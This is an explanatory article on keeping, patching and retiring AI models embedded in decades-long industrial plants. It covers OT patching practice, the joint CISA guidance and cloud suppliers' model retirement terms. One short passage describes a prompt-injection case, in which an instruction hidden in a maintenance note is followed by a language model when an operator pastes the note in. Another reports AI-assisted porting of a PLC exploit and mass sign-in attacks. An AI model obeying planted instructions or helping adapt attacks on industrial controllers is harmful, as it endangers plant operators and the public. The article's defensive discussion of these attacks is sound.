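# Updating and retiring AI models embedded in decades-long industrial deployments

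## Industrial control systems and the AI models inside them

Power stations, refineries, water works and factories depend on computers that measure and control physical processes. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office information technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Some of this equipment now relies on trained AI models. An embedded model is any such model that an industrial system depends on, whether it runs in a device, on a server at the plant or on a supplier's computers. Plants run for decades and seldom change their software, while AI companies replace their models quickly, so someone has to keep each embedded model accurate, correct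 it when it proves faulty and eventually remove it.

### A furnace, from its sensors to the office

An imaginary steel works heats steel in a gas-fired furnace before rolling it, and uses three embedded AI models. A neural network on a server at the plant adjusts the burners. A second model, on the same server, estimates how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a regulated air pollutant, leaves the stack. The third, a large language model, runs on its supplier's computers, and the operators send it questions over a network.

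Engineers usually draw such a plant as a stack of levels numbered 0 to 5, called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, includes a table of the AI that suits each level.

Level 0 is the hardware that touches the process, which on the furnace means the temperature probes, gas meters and valves. People train models on the data these devices supply.

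Level 1 contains the local controllers, small rugged computers that repeatedly read a few sensors and move a few valves. Most use PID control, which reacts to the gap between a measurement and its target, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Craig, Aldrich and colleagues write in the 2011 chapter *Control in the Process Industries* that PID still dominates because it works reasonably well in most applications and needs no model of the process. The furnace also has a safety instrumented system, a separate set of devices that shuts off the gas if the flame fails or the pressure passes a dangerous limit.

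Level 2 holds the screens and supervisory software for one production line. Level 3 holds the systems that serve the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings. The burner network and the emission model run at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the operators' terminal for the language model belongs, even if it is physically in the control room.

The levels of this stack pass readings up and targets down. About once a minute, the burner network sends new gas and air targets to the level 1 controllers, which adjust the valves. The network never moves a valve directly. If an operator switches it off, the controllers keep running on targets that a person types in. This simpler arrangement is the fallback controller. NIST recommends designing OT so that it can step down in this way from full automation to manual operation.

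### Why the equipment stays for decades

Heavy industrial plants are expensive to build and take a long time to pay for themselves. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The challenge of reaching zero emissions in heavy industry*, puts the typical life of a steel or cement plant at around 40 years and of a primary chemical plant at around 30, and says retiring them early would be very costly. *Data on Furnaces and Ovens Product Life, Refurbishment and Energy Sources*, an annex with figures from a 2012 EU study, lists lifetimes of up to 40 years for heat-treatment furnaces and 20 to 40 years for glass furnaces, with container-glass furnaces refurbished about every 12 years.

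Nuclear stations can run longer still. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Subsequent License Renewal*, almost every American commercial plant has a renewed licence to operate for up to 60 years, and owners may now apply for up to 80. The NRC says Congress set the original term at 40 years because customers typically paid off a power plant over that time, not for technical or safety reasons.

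Regulatory approval also discourages change. The NRC licenses each reactor against its own set of requirements, the "licensing basis", and carries that basis forward when it renews the license. The effect used to be stronger in drug manufacturing. Once regulators had licensed a production process, changing its controls meant certifying it again, so companies left the controls alone. Craig and colleagues report that an initiative of the US Food and Drug Administration ended this, which suggests that some of the rigidity comes from rules regulators can rewrite.

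A change that requires shutting down the process has to wait for a planned outage. Most US refineries shut down for major work every three to five years, according to *Refinery Turnarounds 101*, a guide from AFPM, the American refiners' trade association. Planning often starts years ahead, and a complex shutdown can take more than a million hours of labour.

Control equipment usually has a shorter life than the plant around it. NIST gives operational technology (OT) components a life of 10 to 15 years, "and sometimes longer", compared with three to five for office computers. At that rate, a 40-year furnace goes through roughly three or four sets of controls. But some equipment stays in use longer. *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems* (McNamara, 2026) describes modern software running inside systems that went into service 30 years ago. A lifespan of twenty to forty years therefore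 fits the plant and its longest-lived controls better than the average controller. Even 15 years is several times the life of many hosted language models, which suppliers often withdraw within two years.

### What the models do, and how long plants have had them

A trained model is a formula with many adjustable values, called weights. To train the burner network, engineers collect past records of furnace temperatures, gas flow, steel size, and how hot the steel came out. A program runs each record through the formula, compares the result with what happened, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the errors stop falling and the engineers freeze the weights. These weights, which no engineer wrote, determine what the network does, and engineers can learn very little from reading them.

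A large language model works on the same principle at a much larger scale. Its developers train it to continue text, then train it further to answer requests. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. This fits poorly with the industry's habit of testing a device once and trusting the result.

Plants used fitted models long before either of these. Model predictive control, on sale since the early 1980s, uses a model of the process to choose the next control moves. At each step, the software predicts how the furnace would respond to different sequences of gas and air settings over perhaps the next half hour. It picks the sequence that keeps the temperature closest to target without breaking any limit, applies only the first move, then measures again and repeats. Craig and colleagues call it the most successful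 of the advanced control methods and mention one vendor with more than 1,000 installations. Another kind of model, the soft sensor, uses other readings to estimate a quantity that nobody measures directly or that would be expensive to measure.

The furnace's emission model is a soft sensor, and its predecessors date from the 1990s. *Emission monitoring system*, a US patent that goes back to a September 1995 application, describes how to build one. Operators run the plant through a range of conditions while a gas analyser measures what leaves the stack. Software pairs each measurement with the control settings and sensor readings from the same moment, and a model learns to predict the emissions from those settings and readings. In an earlier patent that it discusses, the owner removes the analyser once the model can replace it, and brings in a portable one from time to time as a check. The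 1995 design keeps both the analyser and the model, so that the plant still has figures for the regulator when the analyser breaks down. According to the patent, US federal rules had recently changed to allow predicted emissions in place of measured ones.

The record for steel is less exact. By 2011 Craig and colleagues listed neural-network control of water boxes, which cool the hot steel, among the metals industry's established methods, but they give no date for the first installation. They also report that advanced control of a reheating furnace cuts gas use by 5 per cent, which gives mill owners a reason to want it. A typical plant heats 500,000 tonnes a year with about 65 cubic metres of gas per tonne, so it would save some 1.6 million cubic metres of gas each year.

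### Who is able to change a model

Where a model runs largely settles who can alter it, and plants use four arrangements.

CISA and its partners note that certain modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting local anomalies or balancing loads. The weights are part of the device's installed software, so in practice the manufacturer has to produce any new version, and the plant's engineers decide when to load it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the model stays as it is until someone replaces the device.

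The burner network is an on-site model that runs on a plant server, so the owner has far more freedom to change it. Staff or a hired contractor can retrain it, replace it, or restore an earlier version, provided they have its files, its training data and someone who understands both. However, NIST warns that a plant can lose its supplier's support if it installs third-party software without the supplier's approval.

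By contrast, the supplier controls the hosted language model. It can change the weights, hidden instructions or filters at any time, or switch the model off. The steel works controls only what data it sends, if any. This dependence is not always obvious, since some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to function. CISA and its partners therefore urge owners to find out where each model is hosted, ask whether the product can run on the premises, and specify in the contract that the operator controls when AI features are on.

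A model that keeps learning has no versions in the ordinary sense, because incoming data keep changing it. The 1995 emission patent describes something close to this. Its software stores new measurements as the plant runs, replaces older records of the same operating conditions with them, and retrains the model when its estimates differ too much from the analyser's readings. The engineers who set the thresholds control such a model indirectly, as does anyone or anything that can corrupt the measurements. A badly calibrated analyser, for example, would train the model to reproduce its error. To guard against this, the patent's procedure tests the analyser on gas of known composition before comparing its readings with the model's estimates. The emission model on the example furnace does not learn in service, and its weights stay the same until an engineer replaces them.

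### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published the *Principles* on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The oil company BP and several security firms contributed. The document is the closest thing to a common official position on AI in operational technology (OT).

The guidance mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, meaning software that uses such models to take actions by itself. The agencies exclude traditional statistical modelling and rule-based automation from this focus, though they allow that owners may apply the advice there too. The guidance therefore covers the burner network but mostly doesn't cover a predictive controller built on a simple linear fit. Whether it covers the emission model depends on the mathematics its builder chose. The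 distinction matters little for upkeep, because linear fits and neural networks both become outdated when the plant changes.

The agencies place predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. They prefer that the plant push its data out, so that an AI system has no persistent access to the plant. They are wary of models that act on the process directly, as the burner network does, because problems can escalate before the operators notice, and they want a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

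The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because these models can produce plausible falsehoods. A furnace operator might ask the language model to find a page in the burner manual, but the model would play no part in deciding whether to relight after a flame failure. It is less clear how far this warning applies to other kinds of AI. The agencies say more generally that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, yet their table lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of small predictive models in controllers.

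The disclaimer states that the document imposes no requirements and that all actions under it are voluntary. The document also offers little guidance on aging systems. Its four-stage life cycle runs from secure design to operation and maintenance and does not include retirement.

### Three different faults

People say that a model "has gone wrong" when they mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

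A model can lose accuracy when operating conditions change, even though its weights are the same as when it was approved. In a furnace, for example, the burner tips wear and the gas company changes its blend, and a network trained on the old conditions starts to produce air settings that are too high. CISA and its partners list this as model drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data.

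A security flaw lets an outsider misuse the model or the software around it. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides an instruction in a maintenance note, and the language model follows it when an operator pastes the note in. Newer furnace data would not prevent this. The fix is to change the software, train the model differently or set tighter limits on what the model can access.

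The third fault is misbehaviour that was in the model from the beginning but that people discover late. For example, the burner network might cut the air too far whenever two burners are off and the furnace is nearly empty. Nobody tested that combination, and for nine years it never came up. Then orders fall, the works starts running half-empty, and an operator sees a smoky flame. The model has not drifted or been attacked, and retraining it on recent records may not help if they contain few examples of the condition.

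The categories can overlap, since an attacker who learns of such a weakness might create the conditions that trigger it. But the usual channels for reporting security flaws do not obviously cover a model that simply gives bad advice. CISA and its partners write that an AI vendor should, in addition to disclosing vulnerabilities, tell customers about any sign that the model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The vendor may well be the first to know of a fault, because every plant running the same weights has it and an operator elsewhere may already have encountered it.

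## How plants patch software, and why they often do not

Suppliers were reporting faults in ordinary software to plants long before anyone had to report a fault in an embedded model. Plants developed a routine for handling these reports, and the people who maintain embedded models will inherit it, along with its delays. A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a known fault. Most of the evidence on patching concerns security flaws, because suppliers and governments publish and count them.

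### One patch, from notice to restart

Suppose the supplier of the furnace's supervisory software, which runs the operators' screens, learns that an outsider could take over the screen server by sending it a malformed message. The supplier writes and announces a patch. *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (Pauna and Moulinos, 2013), a white paper for the EU's network security agency ENISA, explains the steps that should follow and why they stall. More recent accounts describe many of the same obstacles.

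A plant first has to learn that a patch exists. Some suppliers phone their customers every month, but others only run a mailing list, and an owner without a service contract often never finds out. The plant then has to work out whether it has the affected version. An office IT department would scan its network, but plants often forbid scans because they can disrupt the equipment. Schraven (2024), in *The complexity of security patching processes within the OT landscape*, studied a logistics firm that handles bulk liquids, watching one supplier install patches and interviewing staff and 12 of the firm's 31 OT suppliers. One weakness Schraven found was the lack of an overview of which systems had which updates.

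An engineer next checks whether the flaw matters on this furnace. The faulty feature may be switched off, or the server may sit where no outsider can send it a message. The engineer can consult published severity scores for help, though Dragos (2026), a company that sells OT security, judged a quarter of the 2025 scores it reviewed to be wrong.

The screen server runs on Windows, so it needs Microsoft's patches as well as the control supplier's. Before the works installs a Microsoft patch, the control supplier has to confirm that its software will still run, and an owner who doesn't wait for that confirmation can lose the warranty. *Does BOD 26-04 Go Far Enough for CPS Security*, a post by Claroty, another OT security company, adds that many equipment makers require their systems to stay at certain patch levels. Pauna and Moulinos report that suppliers install patches every six months to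 a year because more frequent testing and installation cost them too much.

The plant then tests the patch on a copy of the furnace's system. The supplier has already tested it, but on a typical installation, without the programs and settings the plant has added. A faithful copy is expensive, and the tests can take weeks. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old program with the patched one to work out where the flaw was.

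If a patch needs or might need a restart, plants hold it until planned downtime, which in a refinery can be years away. Owners with duplicate servers can avoid the wait by patching the standby machine, switching over to it, checking that it works, and then patching the other one. The steel works has to wait for downtime because it bought only one screen server for the furnace.

On the day of the outage, staff copy the whole server so they can restore it if needed. Small controllers may not have enough memory for this. A contractor then brings in the patch. At Schraven's firm, suppliers carried software in on USB sticks, which can infect even a machine with no network connection. The contractor installs the patch, restarts the server, checks the screens against the furnace and records what changed. If the system has a security certificate, somebody should renew it after the change, but Pauna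 and Moulinos write that the industry tends to ignore this because it takes time and money.

Some owners leave a flaw unpatched because the process never stops, the device has no spare memory, or the supplier no longer exists. An owner may also judge that the patch is more dangerous than the flaw. This can be right, since a patch that slows the server that runs the operators' screens at the wrong moment could do more harm than a flaw no outsider can reach.

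### The IEC process and the 35-day rule

IEC 62443-2-3 covers patching in the IEC 62443 series, the main international standards for industrial security. It came out in 2015 as a technical report, so it offers guidance and is not binding. Under this guidance, the supplier tests each patch against its own product, including patches from companies such as Microsoft, and marks it as approved or not approved. The owner then tests an approved patch at the plant, authorises or rejects it, and records each installation. Owners set their own timetable according to risk. The report also defines a common file format for the supplier's list of patches, so that an owner's software can compare the list with the plant's inventory.

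North American power companies have less freedom because they must follow security standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). One of these standards is CIP-007, and its patching rules cover computer systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid. At least once every 35 days, a company must check its listed sources for new security patches and decide which ones apply. It then has 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way.

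If a company finishes one check on 1 March, the next is due by 5 April. A patch released on 2 March may therefore wait until 5 April for an evaluation and until 10 May for a decision, 69 days in all. Instead of installing the patch, the company can adopt a plan that, for example, blocks a network port until the next outage, and a senior manager can approve an extension. The rule requires the company to record a decision about every patch. For equipment that may run for another decade, this is probably more useful than a deadline that engineers would have to break.

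### What the counts show

Outsiders can seldom see whether plants install patches. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices that were visible from the internet. Fewer than 30 per cent moved to a corrected version within 60 days of a flaw being announced. The sample leaves out controllers behind plant firewalls, where careful owners would put them, so it may over-represent careless owners. A remote scan also cannot show whether an owner protected a device in some other way. The low patching rate is still a concern because exposed devices need patches most urgently.

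The patches themselves used to be poor. Pauna and Moulinos quote Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, as saying that 60 per cent of patches in 2011 did not fix the reported flaw. An owner could therefore go through the whole patching process and remain vulnerable. They also cite a January 2012 conference talk, according to which fewer than half of 364 publicly recorded flaws had a patch at all. The industry was new to patching then, so these figures are not a guide to patches today.

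Dragos' *Launched* (2026), the web page introducing the company's annual review of 2025, reports that 25 per cent of suppliers' advisories offered neither a patch nor any other protection. Dragos judged that 3 per cent of flaws needed immediate action, 71 per cent could wait for the next maintenance period or for some protection around the device, and 27 per cent were not worth fixing. The company's press release gives 26 per cent for the advisories and 2 per cent for the urgent flaws. Rounding may explain the difference, since 3, 71 and 27 add up to 101.

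Dragos gains when official advice looks unreliable, because it sells better advice. But it also tells customers to ignore more than a quarter of all flaws, which a company that wanted only to frighten them would be unlikely to do. If its sorting of flaws is even roughly right, many of the missing patches that look like neglect are the result of sensible triage.

Plant owners who cannot patch need another way to protect their systems, but suppliers seldom describe one. *I Can’t Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) examines all 1,391 entries in a US government catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. It estimates that 65 per cent of them could turn up in industrial plants, mostly in ordinary products such as Windows and web browsers. Suppliers described a specific alternative to patching for only 13 per cent of the catalogue. The 65 per cent figure is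 a loose estimate, because a language model sorted the products into categories and the researchers then judged which categories plants use. The 13 per cent figure comes from analysts who read the suppliers' notices, a tenth of which were read a second time.

Some plants do plan their patching. Parsons, in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, cites a survey by the training organisation SANS in which 34 per cent of respondents said they apply supplier-approved patches on a schedule that engineers have set and tested. Offices are slow to patch too. The security company Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says organisations fully corrected only 26 per cent of the flaws in the same government catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before.

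### Windows XP and WannaCry

In December 2013 Pauna and Moulinos warned that Microsoft would stop supporting Windows XP the following year, leaving newly discovered flaws unpatched. Many control systems ran on XP, and their owners often could not upgrade Windows alone because the control software worked only on XP. Replacing both meant a long shutdown and new approvals.

Microsoft ended general support for Windows XP in April 2014. In March 2017 it patched a serious flaw in Windows file sharing, but only for the versions it still supported and for customers who paid for extended support. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began to spread through that flaw. It copied itself from one computer to the next without anyone clicking on anything, encrypted the files it found and demanded a ransom. Renault halted production at several factories, and hospitals across England cancelled appointments.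 Microsoft then took the unusual step of releasing a free patch for XP.

Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected health service machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for two months. Their owners had not finished the patching routine. People often remember the attack as a story about XP, but *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026), a post for the network equipment maker Cisco, says more carefully that a significant minority of the health service's systems still ran XP and that this contributed to the damage. Those systems had no patch to install, so their owners could only have disconnected them or blocked file sharing.

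The flaw was still causing damage in August 2018, when a variant of WannaCry stopped production lines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a new machine without first checking it for malware. Owners of other unsupported equipment can't expect an emergency patch like the one Microsoft issued for XP. Microsoft was responding to a front-page attack on a system with millions of users, whereas the maker of a controller used in a few dozen steel works faces no such pressure.

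### Faster patching or less exposure

AI has since made flaws easier to find and use. Claroty writes that within weeks of a private preview of the AI model Mythos, leading technology companies had issued updates for hundreds of flaws. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one industrial controller to another model from the same maker. The attempt ended with a controller that no longer worked, which might satisfy an attacker who wanted to sabotage a plant rather than spy on it.

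Attackers are using such tools outside the laboratory too. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), a post by an OT security consultancy, summarises warnings from several governments and companies. In one case, a group used an AI attack tool to try 2,900 sign-ins a minute against Microsoft accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. Those were office accounts, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. But they have increased the speed and volume of attacks, and fast attacks are the hardest for the patch routine to handle.

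On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix software flaws. CISA warns in the directive, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. Agencies must ask four questions about each flaw: whether outsiders can reach the system from a public network, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* shows how the answers determine the deadline.

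| Flaw and system | Manual attack, partial control | Manual attack, total control | Automated attack, partial control | Automated attack, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the catalogue, not reachable | next major upgrade | next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in the catalogue, reachable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In the catalogue, not reachable | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
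| In the catalogue, reachable | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

If a federal agency owned the furnace, it would have 60 days to deal with the flaw in the screen server if attackers could automate the takeover but had not yet done so. Once CISA listed the flaw as exploited, the limit would drop to three days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the accompanying advice, which is to assess the most urgent cases within two hours, secure evidence and apply critical patches within a day, and report within three days. A plant that waits half a year for its supplier's visit cannot meet these timelines.

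The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026 and bind only federal civilian agencies. According to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, CISA has "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to adopt the same practices. Federal agencies also own plenty of industrial equipment, including the heating and power systems of their buildings. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators wants a separate directive for this equipment, though the coalition acknowledges that 26-04 already includes some OT requirements.

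When the directive came out, CISA's Chris Butera told journalists that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks" to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk, Cybersecurity Dive reported. For example, CISA gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to address two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, after its makers released emergency fixes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). But a supplier may need more than three days just to write a patch, and Cybersecurity Dive points out that an agency might then have to disconnect a critical system.

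People who work on industrial systems mostly argue for making the equipment harder to reach. The usual method is segmentation, dividing the network into zones and letting only named machines communicate across the boundaries. The furnace's screen server needs to exchange data only with the controllers, the historian and one engineer's workstation, so a firewall can block all other traffic. Lee also recommends putting a filter in front of the vulnerable machine to inspect each incoming message and drop those that match a known attack. Security companies call this virtual patching, although the flaw remains. Both are compensating controls, which protect a component without correcting its fault. They suit plants because industrial machines communicate with few others and in predictable ways, and because staff can often install these controls without touching the control software.

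Huff and colleagues offer some support for this. They worked out 252 alternatives to patching for 198 flaws, and segmentation came up most often. They rated more than half of the leading techniques highly effective, but these were their own ratings, and no plant had tried the measures against a live attack. Lee's employer, Claroty and Ampyx Cyber all earn money from protecting networks.

The bigger difficulty is that many plants have not properly separated their office and plant networks, a problem Dragos found in 81 per cent of its assessments. It also found stolen credentials for remote access in 73 per cent of all the incidents it has handled, and a firewall does little against someone who logs in with a contractor's password. Lee warns that disconnecting the plant altogether rarely lasts, because staff and contractors set up temporary links to save time and then leave them in place.

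The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Lee calls the approved patch the best option where an owner can apply it. CISA accepts that taking a system off the internet can lengthen the deadline, and Ampyx Cyber notes that reachability is the only one of the four questions whose answer an owner controls. The table shows these longer deadlines, with one important exception. When attackers are already using an automated attack that gives total control, the agency has three days whether or not the system is reachable from the internet. A system that is unreachable from the internet may also still be exposed, since an intruder already inside the office network may need only one careless connection to reach the furnace.

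The steel works should limit access first, because its staff can do much of that this month, while patching has to wait for an outage. They should still install the patch when the outage comes.

### From software patches to models

Much of the patching routine would work for embedded models with little change. The plant needs to know which models and versions it has, and someone has to tell it when one proves faulty. It would keep a copy of the old weights for the same reason it keeps a copy of the old server. A new neural network for the burners would probably also have to wait for a quiet period, even if loading it takes only a minute, because the engineers will want to watch the furnace afterwards.

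Network protections carry over less well to AI models. A filter can block a malformed message that an attacker would use to take over a screen server, but it can't block the burner model's fault in a nearly empty furnace, because the readings that trigger the fault are genuine and come from the furnace's own sensors. Plants have to contain such a fault by limiting what the model may do.

The largest difference is what a correction changes. Programmers who fix the screen server can usually identify the faulty lines, which in this case fail to check the length of a message. They rewrite those lines and leave the rest alone. The new version can still cause problems elsewhere, so plants test it, but the engineers know where to look first.

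A neural network uses the same weights for a full furnace and an empty one, and for thick steel and thin, so engineers cannot change the lines of code for one condition alone. When they retrain it on examples of the nearly empty furnace, the air settings may change under every other condition as well. Most of the changes will be tiny and some will be improvements. But the new model may get an input wrong that the old one handled correctly, and the engineers have no list of changed lines to show them where to look. It is also harder to check whether an update affects a particular plant. An owner can safely skip a software patch for a feature the plant never uses, but a retrained network may behave differently in the conditions the furnace meets every day.

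## How long suppliers keep a model available

An owner who distrusts a software patch can leave the old version running for years, but the steel works' hosted language model stops when the supplier retires it. Suppliers publish their retirement rules and change them often. In July 2025, Microsoft typically set a model's earliest retirement date a year after launch. Its current policy sets a fixed date 18 months after launch.

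### From launch to shutdown

Suppose the works rents its furnace assistant through Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that offers models from OpenAI and many other developers. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date 18 months after its launch for general use. Anyone can adopt the model in the first 12 months. After that, only subscriptions that have already used that version can deploy it, so a sister mill with a new subscription could no longer copy an assistant that the works had spent months approving.

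Microsoft names a model's official replacement only 90 to 120 days before the retirement date because, it says, models improve so fast that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers switch. It does not grant extensions. It emails the subscription owner at least 60 days before retirement, but that person may be an IT manager or contractor who has never seen the equipment that depends on the model.

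On a model's last day, Microsoft automatically moves most kinds of deployment to the replacement. If the customer has chosen never to upgrade, every request instead fails with the error "410 Gone". Customers who reserve their own capacity always have to move themselves. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft switched users of two GPT-4o versions in eight regions to GPT-5.1. It had not previously offered GPT-5.1 on those users' type of deployment, so anyone who wanted to test it first had to use another type.

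Once a model is retired, the works should choose to have requests to it return an error rather than go to a replacement. An operator who sees "410 Gone" will complain and open the paper manual. With a replacement, the operator gets a fluent answer from a model that nobody at the works has tested, and may not notice the change for months.

Google also redirects requests on its Gemini API, the service it runs for software developers. On 18 September 2026, it wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November, it announced that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a compilation of Google's announcements.

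Old software may still stop working after redirection, because the newer model no longer supports some of the older one's settings. One is temperature, which controls how random the answers are. An engineer might have set it to zero to make test results more repeatable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also removed this setting from the latest version of its interface, according to its *Model deprecations*.

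A supplier can also close an entire service. On 1 July 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, announced that it would shut down its GitHub Models service for every customer on 30 July (GitHub, 2026). It scheduled short interruptions for 16 and 23 July to help customers prepare. Plants would benefit from more of these interruptions, because engineers can see which screens stop working while the service still exists.

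### The terms compared

Amazon's equivalent of Foundry is Amazon Bedrock, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets out the rules for models launched there on or after 7 September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic publish terms for customers who buy from them directly. Google Cloud's rules for businesses are separate from those of the Gemini API. Microsoft has separate terms for Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies. The last column of the table covers fine-tuned models, which are base models trained further on a customer's own examples.

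| Service | End date | Notice | On the end date | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (Bedrock) | Earliest date appears on each model's card | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail | Existing ones run through the notice period; no new training |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | 18 months after launch, 12 for some models | At least 60 days | Automatic replacement or failed requests | A year after the base model, for those listed |
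| Microsoft (Azure Government) | Same as Foundry, later if the replacement is late | At least 60 days, with a warning at 30 | Automatic replacement if a matching one exists | No separate dates listed |
| OpenAI | Set when notice begins | 6 months; 3 for specialised models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers can rent dedicated capacity | Same day as the base model |
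| Anthropic | At least a year after launch for current models | At least 60 days | Requests fail | No terms listed |
| Google (Gemini API) | Set model by model | No minimum stated | Automatic replacement or shutdown | No terms listed |
| Google Cloud | Set once the next stable version is out | No minimum stated | Requests fail | No new training in the last month |

Suppliers do not always keep to their general terms. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, but on 14 October 2026 it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, and its deprecation page does not explain why. Under Microsoft's schedule from June 2026, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are available for only 12 months. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after launching it. It launched Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October as its most capable model and will start redirecting requests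 for it nine weeks later, on 15 December.

Under Bedrock's rules, once the notice period begins, AWS may cut off an existing customer who hasn't used the model for 15 days. A plant that shuts down a furnace for a month to replace its lining could therefore lose the furnace's AI assistant months before the model's end date.

The same model can also have several end dates. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule listed it until 14 October 2026 for commercial customers, and its Azure Government schedule listed it until 14 October 2027. Resellers can set other dates. T-Systems, a German IT company, planned to drop Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 30 November 2026, according to its *Scheduled for Retirement*, though Anthropic will not retire either before June 2027. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer with a fine-tuned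 model asks why one Google page gives an October 2026 retirement date and another gives none. The plant therefore has to follow the terms of the company that serves its requests, which may be neither the model's developer nor the firm that sold it the assistant.

Government customers generally get no more time than commercial ones. Microsoft counts the 18 months from the commercial launch, so a model that reaches Azure Government six months later has at most a year left there, unless Microsoft extends it. The replacement usually arrives about 30 days before the old model retires, and Microsoft postpones the retirement if necessary to preserve those 30 days. Government customers can test the replacement earlier on the commercial cloud if their rules let them send plant data there.

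Fine-tuning ties a plant more closely to one supplier. If a plant has fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its maintenance notes, its version will stop working in January 2027 at OpenAI but could run until October 2027 at Microsoft. Either way, the plant has to repeat the training on a successor. That may not be possible at OpenAI, which will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from existing self-service customers on 6 January 2027.

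### Twenty-five years on 18-month models

Suppose the furnace assistant must run for 25 years (300 months) and each model stays available for 18 months after launch. If the plant switches to each new model on launch day, it needs 17 models (300 ÷ 18 ≈ 16.7, rounded up). Few plants would switch that quickly. If the plant starts using each model six months after launch, it gets 12 months from each and needs 25 models.

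These figures do not include time for revalidation, the tests and approvals a changed model needs before the plant may use it. The table adds six months for that.

| When the works gets each model | Revalidation | Approved running time per model | Models needed in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch day | None | 18 months | 17 |
| Six months after launch | None | 12 months | 25 |
| Launch day | 6 months | 12 months | 25 |
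| Six months after launch | 6 months | 6 months | 50 |

In the last case, the works uses each model for a third of the model's life. To avoid gaps, the engineers have to test the next model during the six months the current one runs, so they are testing for all 25 years. If they start testing only when the old model has stopped, they need 25 models and the assistant is off half the time.

Some models are available for less than 18 months. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its version name. A six-month delay and six months of tests would take up all of a 12-month life, leaving no time to run the model. For example, if the works started testing GPT-5.5 on Foundry in late October 2026, it would approve the model in late April 2027, just as Microsoft retires it.

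Notice periods are also too short for this kind of testing. Microsoft makes a replacement available about 90 days before it retires the old model, which is half the time the works needs. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would leave the works four months short. The engineers would have to pick a successor themselves before the notice arrives. They usually can, because newer models tend to be available by then, but they may pick one that the supplier later decides not to recommend.

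The works cannot change the 18 months that a supplier keeps a model available, but it can shorten the six months it takes to put one into service. An assistant that only finds pages in a manual needs less testing than one whose advice an operator acts on. With a stored set of questions and correct answers, engineers could reject an unsuitable model within a day. If they cut revalidation to two weeks and started on launch day, the works would need 18 models to cover the 25 years.

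### Withdrawal without notice

Suppliers retire some models before their published end dates. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shortened notice if it has security or compliance problems. OpenAI makes a similar exception for safety and compliance. Neither company's lifecycle page gives a minimum notice period for these cases.

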